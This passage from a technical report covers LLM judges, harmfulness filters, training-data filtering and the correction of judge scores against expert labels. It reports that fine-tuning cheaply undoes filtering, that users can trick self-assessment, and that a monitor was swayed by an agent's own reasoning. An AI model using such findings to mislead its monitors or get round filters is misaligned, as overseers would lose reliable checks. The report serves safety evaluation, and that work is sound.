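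Menezes and colleagues recommend recording the judge's refusals for each item. An expert or a judge without the safeguards, such as a helpful-only or open-weight model, then has to mark the answers the first judge refused to mark. The evaluator also has to check any substitute judge against experts, because it may be stricter or more lenient than the first.

### When a newer version replaces the judge

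A series of evaluations can run longer than its judge model stays available. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations. The two GPT versions put a third of the proposals on different sides of the cut-off.

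Mistral-Small was the worst case. Version 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each. When it replaced version 3.1, 59% of the top-ranked proposals changed. About 45% changed on average when a single version scored the proposals twice, so most of the change was not due to the switch. That instability is a problem in itself, and the new version's scores also barely distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. Its scores for code reviews did not have this problem, so a judge that works on one task still needs testing on another.

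Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a fixed set of items, using about 200 requests, before it takes over. If more than half its scores land on one value, the evaluator should not use the new judge. If the ranking of the items changes more than it does when the same version scores them again, the evaluator should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If the scores have only shifted up or down overall, a correction may be enough. For GPT-5.5, such a correction reduced disagreement at the cut-off from 33% to 19%, which would still be high for a release decision.

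Providers do not always announce model changes, so the evaluator should also repeat the check during a long series. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) mixed items with fixed human marks into the stream of new answers. The items never change, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected an unannounced switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 test runs.

Saving the reference model's answers makes a change of judge much less damaging, because the new judge can rescore them. Suppose the reference model scored 60 in June and a new model scores 57 in September under a stricter judge. The new model appears to be three points behind, but if the September judge gives the reference model's saved answers a 52, the new model is five points ahead.

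## Letting models decide what counts as harmful

A judge that marks an answer usually has a question and a rubric, while a harmfulness filter often has only a piece of text and a general description of what is hazardous. Developers and evaluators use these filters to remove hazardous documents from training data, choose the prompts for a test, and flag harmful conversations or answers.

A false positive is harmless material that the filter flags, and a false negative is harmful material that it misses. How serious each mistake is depends on what the filter is used for. Test prompts have two rows in the table because an evaluator may want either to keep hazardous questions out or to collect them.

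| Use | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning training data | The model loses useful knowledge, such as ordinary microbiology | The model learns something hazardous, which nobody can recall once the weights are public |
| Keeping hazardous questions out of a capability test | The test loses the questions closest to the real danger | The test spreads hazardous information, or provokes refusals that look like inability |
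| Collecting harmful prompts to test safeguards | A model that rightly answers a harmless prompt looks unsafe | The test leaves out attacks that the filter does not recognise |
| Flagging conversations or answers | Reviewers waste time, or the system blocks a legitimate user | Misuse continues unnoticed |

Most filters give each item a score, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which to act. Lowering the threshold raises recall (the share of harmful material that the filter catches) but usually lowers precision (the share of flagged material that is harmful).

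### Building a training-data filter

Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for a large model to read at a reasonable cost. Developers can instead clear most of them with a cheap screen and save a better classifier for the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology in three steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons.
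2. A text search looked for these terms in every training document. It cleared any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main training set.
3. ModernBERT-Large, a much smaller model, classified the rest. It had learned from 198,184 examples, with experts' labels for the biology and a language model's labels for general text.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the final model. The large models worked only on the list and the labels, but any mistake there affected the whole training set. For instance, a hazardous document that avoids the listed terms never reaches the classifier. If the search catches 95% of hazardous documents and the classifier catches 90% of those, the two stages together catch 85.5%.

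A filter with high recall may still let a particular fact through, because the same fact can appear in many documents. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the relevant documents and its misses are independent. A fact that appears in ten documents has a 40% chance of surviving in at least one, and a fact that appears in 50 has a 92% chance. One surviving mention may be too little for a model to learn from, but widely published knowledge is hard to remove completely.

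O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter removed every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. This took out 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the documents for a final training phase, which had a larger share of specialist material. In a weaker version of the filter, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase and approved nearly half of them.

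The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they could not compare the possible answers side by side. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, had generally failed within several hundred steps.

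Because the models differed only in their data, this is good evidence that filtering caused the loss of knowledge. But the test conditions favored the filter. The keyword list and the text for the fine-tuning attacks came from the same documents, which came from the same project as the test questions, a public benchmark called WMDP-Bio. A developer who does not know in advance which knowledge will matter should expect the filter to miss more. The models were also weak by frontier standards, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the benchmark's four-option questions.

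Filtering also did not stop the models from using hazardous text in the prompt, and they did well when given a passage that contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find such a passage by searching, a person can too. This is true, but a novice may still need help to understand it. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, stopped the models from using the passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages.

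### Stronger filters and the price of undoing them

A document can be harmless apart from two or three sentences. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the useful part or keep the hazardous part. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. During training, they either kept the models from learning from the flagged tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they tried instead to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

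At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size Rathi and Radford trained, the model with token filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford also found that an inaccurate classifier could still work if they lowered its threshold and trained a large enough model, though this removed more harmless text.

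*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes removing viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filter relied on a public database that records which organism each protein comes from, so no language model was needed to decide what was hazardous. Filtering again had more effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter, but by only 0.071 with it. The filter made almost no difference to predictions for other proteins.

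However, further training on the removed proteins restored the lost ability for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 and that undoing the paper's filter would cost under $100. Resisting ten thousand training steps is therefore a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but a small obstacle for an attacker with the right data and some skill in machine learning. Finding or assembling the data may cost more than the computing.

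The average effect also hid large differences between virus families. The largest filtered model became much worse at predicting mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, with a drop of 0.342. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was only 0.018. This is probably partly because the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their scores had further to fall. A developer who checked only the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had worked for influenza.

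### Half the biology data, and no visible loss

Developers of frontier models reveal little about how they filter their training data. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. OpenAI's gpt-oss study provides a little more evidence.

OpenAI reused the GPT-4o filters for gpt-oss and also cut several of its biology datasets by about half. To see whether this cut had weakened gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two scored about the same.

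The result is weak evidence about filtering because o4-mini is a different model, and any other advantage that gpt-oss had in biology could have hidden a loss caused by filtering. A second gpt-oss trained on the full data would have been a fairer comparison, like the one O'Brien and colleagues made with their smaller models, but training it would have been very expensive.

Halving a dataset is also very different from removing a subject. If a fact appears in ten documents and OpenAI discards half the dataset at random, five of those documents remain on average, and the chance of losing all ten is one in 1,024. The comparison is also weak evidence about the GPT-4o filters, which targeted hazardous material and may have removed important knowledge that the biology tests did not cover.

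Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no "easy wins", but suggest that attackers might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology data. That suggestion is plausible for ordinary biology, where extra data seems to have made little difference. The comparison does not support it for the documents that the hazard filters removed, because neither model was shown to have learned from them.

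### Choosing the prompts for a test

When a model chooses the test material, the test can miss the same kinds of harmful prompts that the model misses. Suppose an evaluator has 100 harmful prompts and keeps the 80 that a model recognises as harmful. A safeguard built on the same model blocks 78 of those 80 but only two of the other 20. It appears to block 97.5% of attacks when tested on the selected prompts, but it blocks only 80% of the full set. The evaluator can reduce this problem by adding prompts that people wrote or chose without using the model, especially ones that describe a harmful task in innocent terms.

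A similar overlap affected Rathi and Radford's main result. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to remove non-medical documents from their medical test texts, then removed unrelated tokens with the same method that had supplied labels for their training filter. If that method failed to recognise some kind of medical language, that language could stay in the training data but be removed from the test. The seven-thousandfold figure comes from these texts. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the models on medical exam questions written by other people, and the filtered models scored around chance on two sets. This supports the claim that the filter removed medical knowledge, but not the exact size of the effect.

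Models can also help remove bad questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. They discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. This filtering makes the test a better measure of knowledge, but it may also remove a few sound questions, because a model that knows the subject can sometimes guess the question from the options.

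### Asking a model to assess its own conversations

A filter on live conversations has to process far more text than any test contains. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses the model that has just answered the user as the filter. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it, with a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and has only a few more words to write.

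On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%. The classifier was itself a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between two models. They would equal the detection rate for real harm only if the classifier made no mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the classifier catches 800. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 800, it catches 624. It may also catch anywhere from none to all of the 200 that the classifier missed, so its true recall is between 62.4% and 82.4%. If the two models tend to miss the same conversations, its true recall will be near the bottom of that range.

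Some apparent false positives may also be correct. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This is better evidence of its value than the agreement figures, because it shows that self-assessment adds to the existing methods. But a user who tricks Claude into seeing a harmful request as innocent may also mislead the assessment, so Anthropic uses self-assessment as one of several methods.

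### Why most flags are wrong

Because harmful conversations are rare, most of the conversations a filter flags can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is only 1%. Suppose a service has one million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter catches 78% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 780 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are right.

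In general, if *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate,

precision = *hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *h*. If only ten conversations in the million were harmful, about one flag in 1,300 would be right. In the original example, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.08% to make half the flags right.

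A reviewer would need almost 900 hours to read 10,770 flagged conversations at five minutes each. A second, more careful model can shorten the list. If it keeps 90% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the harmless ones, about 1,200 remain, of which 58% are harmful. It also removes another 78 harmful conversations that the developer will then miss. This calculation assumes that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both flag conversations because of the same alarming words, the second will remove fewer false alarms.

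### What human reviewers add

People can check a flag against information that the model does not have, such as who wrote the prompt and why. A case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much this can matter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's biological-weapons filters did not cover its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had used, for eleven months. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all their messages for harmful biology.

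Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. A full human review was possible only because the search was very selective. Flagging 1% of the 133 million exchanges would have produced 1.3 million flags.

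Reviewers can read the flagged transcripts to learn how many flags are right, but to estimate how much the model missed, they must also read a random sample of the unflagged ones. The sample must be large because harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which is the rate of harmful conversations in the invented example above.

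Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. A request for one product review is harmless, but thousands of similar requests may come from a fraud operation. Anthropic has used models to summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, so that reviewers can see such patterns and decide which conversations to read. Reviewers may miss what the summaries leave out, so they still need access to some of the original text.

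### When a filter blocks as well as flags

A classifier that wrongly blocks a request deprives the user of an answer, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Anthropic sets its blocking classifiers with a "safety margin", so they also block some harmless and low-risk requests that resemble harmful ones. It made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?", the user was passed to a less capable model. Anthropic later fixed that example.

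Blocking also interferes with evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when safeguard refusals counted as failures. The lower score reflects what users of the public service get rather than the model's capability.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that many of the earlier blocks prevented little harm. But the number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful requests now get through, so the developer also has to remeasure recall after such a change.

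### Apologies and alarming words

Filters and safety judges can react to how an answer sounds. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this with 11 judge models from five families. They took answers to sensitive prompts and made a copy of each that began with an apology, such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The rest of the answer, including anything harmful, stayed the same. They asked each judge which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology.

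The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, in which the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the answers changed the result by up to 29 points. Fake references to authoritative sources usually made an answer look slightly less safe, while longer wording made little difference. Larger judges were not consistently harder to mislead. A panel of judges did better than a single judge but still reacted to these features.

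Close agreement with human reviewers did not guarantee resistance either. If most of the safe answers in a sample begin with an apology, a judge can match the human verdicts by treating an apology as a sign of safety. It will then wrongly rate as safe an answer that apologises but still gives the harmful instructions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges.

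A much newer system has shown a similar weakness. In several cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a model to review the transcripts. This monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning, including its argument that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Claude's explanation influenced the monitor as an apology influences a safety judge, although here the explanation repeated what Anthropic had told Claude.

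The opposite mistake is to treat alarming text as dangerous. An answer can name a pathogen, promise mass casualties and list impressive equipment without containing a step that anyone could follow. A judge that looks for threatening language will rate that answer as more dangerous than one that calmly corrects the temperature that was making an experiment fail, even though the correction is more useful to an attacker. Keywords were also a poor guide in the *Deep Ignorance* filter, where the classifier approved nearly half of the final-phase documents that the keyword search had flagged.

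An evaluator can make both mistakes less likely by asking the judge separately whether the model refused, whether the answer gives specific steps, and whether those steps would work. Answering the last question often takes an expert. Before relying on the judge, the evaluator can also give it pairs of answers that differ only in tone, such as the same instructions with and without an apology, or the same vague threat in plain and dramatic language. If the verdicts within a pair differ, the judge is reacting to the wording.

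## Checking a judge against experts and correcting its scores

An evaluator can find out how often a judge's marks are right by comparing them with expert labels for the same answers. Pairs of answers that differ only in tone can show that the judge reacts to wording, but they don't measure how often it is right. If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, the evaluator may also be able to correct the judge's scores on answers the experts didn't label.

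The comparison depends on the quality of the experts' marks. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object that researchers treat correlation with human scores as proof that a judge works, without checking that the human scores measure the right thing. In one popular test of text summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while viewing five summaries together. Later studies had judges rate single summaries or pairs, on scales up to 3, 10 or 100, and some changed the definition of fluency. Correlations between such marks are hard to interpret, so the experts and the judge should work from the same instructions.

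The experts also shouldn't see the judge's verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which measures how often AI systems recommend items missing from a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which biased the human labels towards that verdict.

### What each measure catches

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the expert give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If experts find 10 of 100 answers dangerous, a judge that labels every answer harmless agrees with them 90% of the time but misses all 10 dangerous answers.

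Cohen's kappa allows for this by removing the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If an expert passes 20 of 100 answers, a judge passes 15, and 10 of those answers are the same, then they also agree on 75 fails, and their agreement is 85%. Two graders who passed answers at random at those rates would agree 71% of the time (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.85). Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48, which is much less impressive than 85%. Kappa still does not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Here, the judge failed half of the answers that the expert passed.

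Graded scores need other measures. In this invented example, an expert and two judges score five answers out of 100:

| Answer | Expert | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The mean offset is the judge's average score minus the expert's. It is +20 for judge A and zero for judge B, even though B ranks the answers in the reverse of the expert's order. Rank correlation compares only the order, so it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Rank correlation alone would miss A's inflated scores, and the mean offset alone would make B look accurate.

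The intraclass correlation (ICC) reflects agreement on both the order and the level of scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or random error. Judge A ranks the answers perfectly but scores each one 20 points too high, so its ICC is only 0.56 in the usual version for absolute agreement. RAND's comparison of judge prompts used the average absolute error, which keeps positive and negative errors from canceling out but doesn't show whether a judge scores too high or too low.

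A judge's false positives and false negatives can offset each other, so its overall rate can be close to correct even when it mislabels many items. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these 24 mistakes changed the measured rate by only four percentage points. That judge would be adequate for estimating an overall rate but much less adequate for deciding which individual items to remove.

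High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge that grades 85% of answers correctly can overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further information about the judge's mistakes, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart. For a gap of two points, the judge would need to grade 99% of each model's answers correctly.

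### Experts disagree too

An evaluator cannot expect a judge to agree with experts much more closely than the experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured this limit for professional questions in law and finance, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. For 101 questions, two experts and three candidate judges marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion.

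The two experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both averaged about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. Even a better judge could hardly have scored higher against labels on which the experts themselves disagreed this much, so 0.60 is less mediocre than it would look on its own. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it was cheap.

A judge can score slightly above the ceiling without having more expertise than the experts, for instance because it applies the rubric more consistently than either of them. It could also match the ceiling and still make mistakes on criteria where the two experts agreed. It helps to check those criteria separately, because a disagreement there is more likely to be the judge's error.

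If the ceiling is low, the rubric may be the problem, and the evaluator should try to clarify it before looking for a better judge. Chehbouni and colleagues note that when people are very unsure of their own labels, the correlation between a judge and those labels may look better than it should.

### A judge with the right order and the wrong scores

PRBench's criteria are narrow, and none of its questions concern weapons. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to the kind of judgement that dangerous-capability evaluations need. It examined 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families in chemistry and biology.

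The study measured each model's knowledge, defence and harm. The knowledge test had 3,773 multiple-choice questions and needed no judge. For defence, an automated attacker held 298 five-round conversations with each model, pressing harder as each one went on, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, judged how well the model resisted. For harm, each model received 200 open questions, and the same judge scored how usable the answers were whenever the model complied. Both scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better for defence and worse for harm.

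Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harm answers, without knowing which model had produced each one or how the judge had scored it.

| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ICC with one another | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Judge's ICC with the experts' average | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Judge's rank correlation with the experts' average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
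| 95% interval for the rank correlation | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.38 to 0.79 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Mean offset | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were far too high on both the defence and harm scales. The high defence scores made the models look safer than the experts thought they were, while the high harm scores made their answers look more dangerous.

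The experts' standards account for a small part of the offset. One expert was consistently stricter than the other two and never used the top of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched that expert's harm scores to cover the full range, the offset fell from 18.4 to 15.4 points.

A constant offset would be easy to subtract, but the judge's error depended on how serious the case was. These are the median offsets, grouped by the verdict that most of the experts gave:

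| Experts' verdict | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The judge's defence scores were close to the experts' when a model had resisted, but dozens of points too high when it had given in. Its harm scores were about right for the most harmful answers but far too high for harmless ones.

Subtracting the average offset would therefore introduce new mistakes. If experts would give one conversation 95 for defence and another 30, the judge would give them 98.5 and 76, based on the median offsets above. Subtracting 23.8 would change these scores to 74.7 and 52.2. With a pass mark of 80, the model in the first conversation would fail when it should pass, and the model in the second would still score 22.2 points higher than the experts' rating. Evaluators therefore can't use such a judge to decide whether a model meets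 a fixed threshold.

The judge can still rank models, because both conversations keep their order, and Jin and colleagues claim no more than that. But they checked the ranking of individual items, and 50 items spread over 12 models leave only about four per model. The ranking is believable where the models are far apart. Defence scores ran from 60.2 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8, a gap that is hard to explain by judge error. The average harm scores all lay between 69.3 and 78.0, and differences that small could easily come from a judge whose error varies by almost 30 points with severity.

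One remedy is isotonic calibration, which fits a never-decreasing curve to convert each judge score into the score the experts would probably have given. It can correct an offset that changes along the scale. The correction moved the models' average harm scores to between 51.5 and 56.1 and mostly preserved their order. But the curve was fitted to 50 answers and would need checking on others before anyone compared the new scores with a threshold.

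Expert marks also can't fix a questionable scoring rule. Jin and colleagues counted an empty reply as a successful refusal. Claude Opus 4 returned nothing in 68% of its turns, probably because a filter in the provider's service removed the text. Its defence score was 89.9 overall and 72.8 in conversations with at least one visible reply. If every entirely empty conversation had scored zero, the overall score would have been 27.1. The 89.9 describes the service users get, and the 27.1 is a worst case if someone gets around the filter.

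Narrower questions should leave a judge less room for this kind of error. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had security experts divide ten staged computer intrusions into 280 checkpoints, such as whether an agent had found a particular trace of the attack and proposed a complete repair. Three models marked every report independently. They could check each report against known facts because the researchers had carried out the attacks themselves.

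Evaluators sometimes report the share of a judge's scores that fall within one point of an expert's when the scale is short. This figure means little unless the reader knows the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 2, a judge that always gives 1 will be within one point every time.

### When judges agree only with one another

Checking a judge against other judges costs less than hiring experts, but it can miss scores that are too high. Jin and colleagues had judges from five other model families rescore some of the material. On 90 defence conversations, four of the five had rank correlations with GPT-4o mini of between 0.79 and 0.85, slightly higher than GPT-4o mini's correlation with the experts. The ranking of the 12 models by defence hardly changed when the average of the five judges replaced GPT-4o mini (a correlation of 0.99). Only comparison with the experts' scores showed that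 GPT-4o mini's defence scores were 24 points too high.

On harm, the judges agreed less with one another (0.42 to 0.58 on 360 answers) than GPT-4o mini did with the experts (0.63). The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but agreement among judges can evidently be higher or lower than agreement with people, so it is a poor substitute for it.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied the problem with 42 judges and questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. For 1,182 of the answers they had marks from three people and five models. The figures are average correlations between pairs of graders:

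| What the graders marked | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer made things up | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Whether it met the task's stated requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less, so they were consistent about something other than what the people valued. The gap was far smaller on the third question, which has a checkable answer. In a separate comparison of pairs of health answers, the judges' kappa was 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people.

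The choice of reference can hide this gap. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation on the third question rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 that two people reached with each other. It rose because an average of three people's marks contains less random error than one person's marks and is easier to match, not because the judges had become better than people. A fair comparison sets aside one person, then measures both that person and the judge against the other two. The FUSE judge's scores were also compared with the average of three experts, so if anything the table above overstates how well it did.

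Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on about 10%. If they are all wrong on the same answers, the vote is still wrong on 20%, and those wrong votes are unanimous. Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging more judges moved the result towards the judges' common view rather than the human one. Training judges on human marks made them use more of the scale, but brought their scores only slightly closer to people's.

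None of these questions was about weapons. But a judge rating an attack plan's usability also has no answer key, which is a reason to expect the larger gap.

### Correcting a pass rate

For yes-or-no marks, the evaluator can correct the total without knowing which individual marks are wrong. This takes two figures from the expert sample. Sensitivity is the share of truly passing answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of truly failing answers that it fails. The correction is

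true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 40% of a model's answers as usable by an attacker, the corrected rate is (0.40 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1), which is 0.20 / 0.70, or about 0.29. If 286 of 1,000 answers are truly usable, the judge passes about 257 of them. It also wrongly passes about 143 of the other 714, which makes 400 in all and matches the observed 40%.

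The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges by writing the observed pass rate as the sum of the rates of correct and incorrect passes, then solving for the true pass rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the figures above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 67%. A model with a true rate of 90% would appear to have a rate of 83%, so the judge would understate the danger of the models that matter most. It would also shrink every gap between models by 30%, so a new model that was truly ten points ahead of its reference would appear seven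 points ahead.

### What a small expert sample can support

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and a small sample makes them uncertain. Let *p* be the observed rate among *n* answers that the judge marked and *θ* the corrected rate. Let *q*₁ be the sensitivity, estimated from *m*₁ truly passing answers, and *q*₀ the specificity, estimated from *m*₀ truly failing ones. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

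[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Suppose the judge in the example marks 1,000 answers, and the experts supply 50 passing and 50 failing answers for the check. The margin around the corrected 29% is then about 13 points either way, from 16% to 41%. A version that Lee and colleagues adjust for small samples gives 14% to 40%. The uncorrected 40% would have a margin of only three points, so it would look much more precise, but its interval would not include the corrected rate. If the danger threshold were 35%, the uncorrected score would be above it, while the corrected interval would include rates on both sides of it.

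About four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the answers are failures and the judge is worse at recognising them. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten expert labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten points wide, but the corrected rate is zero, so the formula cuts off the half of the interval below zero. In the example above, an interval of that width would need about 560 labels, split equally between the two kinds, even if the judge marked an unlimited number of answers.

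With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three labels of one kind for a film catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. This happens when the judge passes fewer answers than would be expected from its estimated false-pass rate alone. A negative rate is obviously wrong, but the same sampling error could as easily have produced a wrong rate that looked believable.

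The correction magnifies errors more when the judge is weaker, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. For the judge above, this divisor is 0.7, so any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1.4. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the divisor would be 0.2, and the error would grow fivefold.

The correction can also bias a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that this happens when an evaluator uses one set of expert labels for several models and the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose a tested model and its reference both have a true rate of 30%, but the tested model writes more persuasively, so the judge's specificity is 0.70 for it and 0.80 for the reference. The judge reports 48% for the tested model and 41% for the reference. If the evaluator corrects both with the reference's figures,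 they become 40% and 30%. The correction widens the gap from seven points to ten, although the true gap is zero. To avoid this, the experts should mark answers from each model, and the evaluator should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each.

The method still works if, as often happens, the share of passing answers differs between the expert sample and the full test, provided that the judge's accuracy on passing answers and its accuracy on failing answers are each the same in both. That condition can easily fail, because a strong model's wrong answers are likely to be more plausible than a weak model's, so the specificity measured on last year's answers may be too high for this year's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of answers, which helps if the evaluator knows how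 to group them.

### Estimating the judge and the model together

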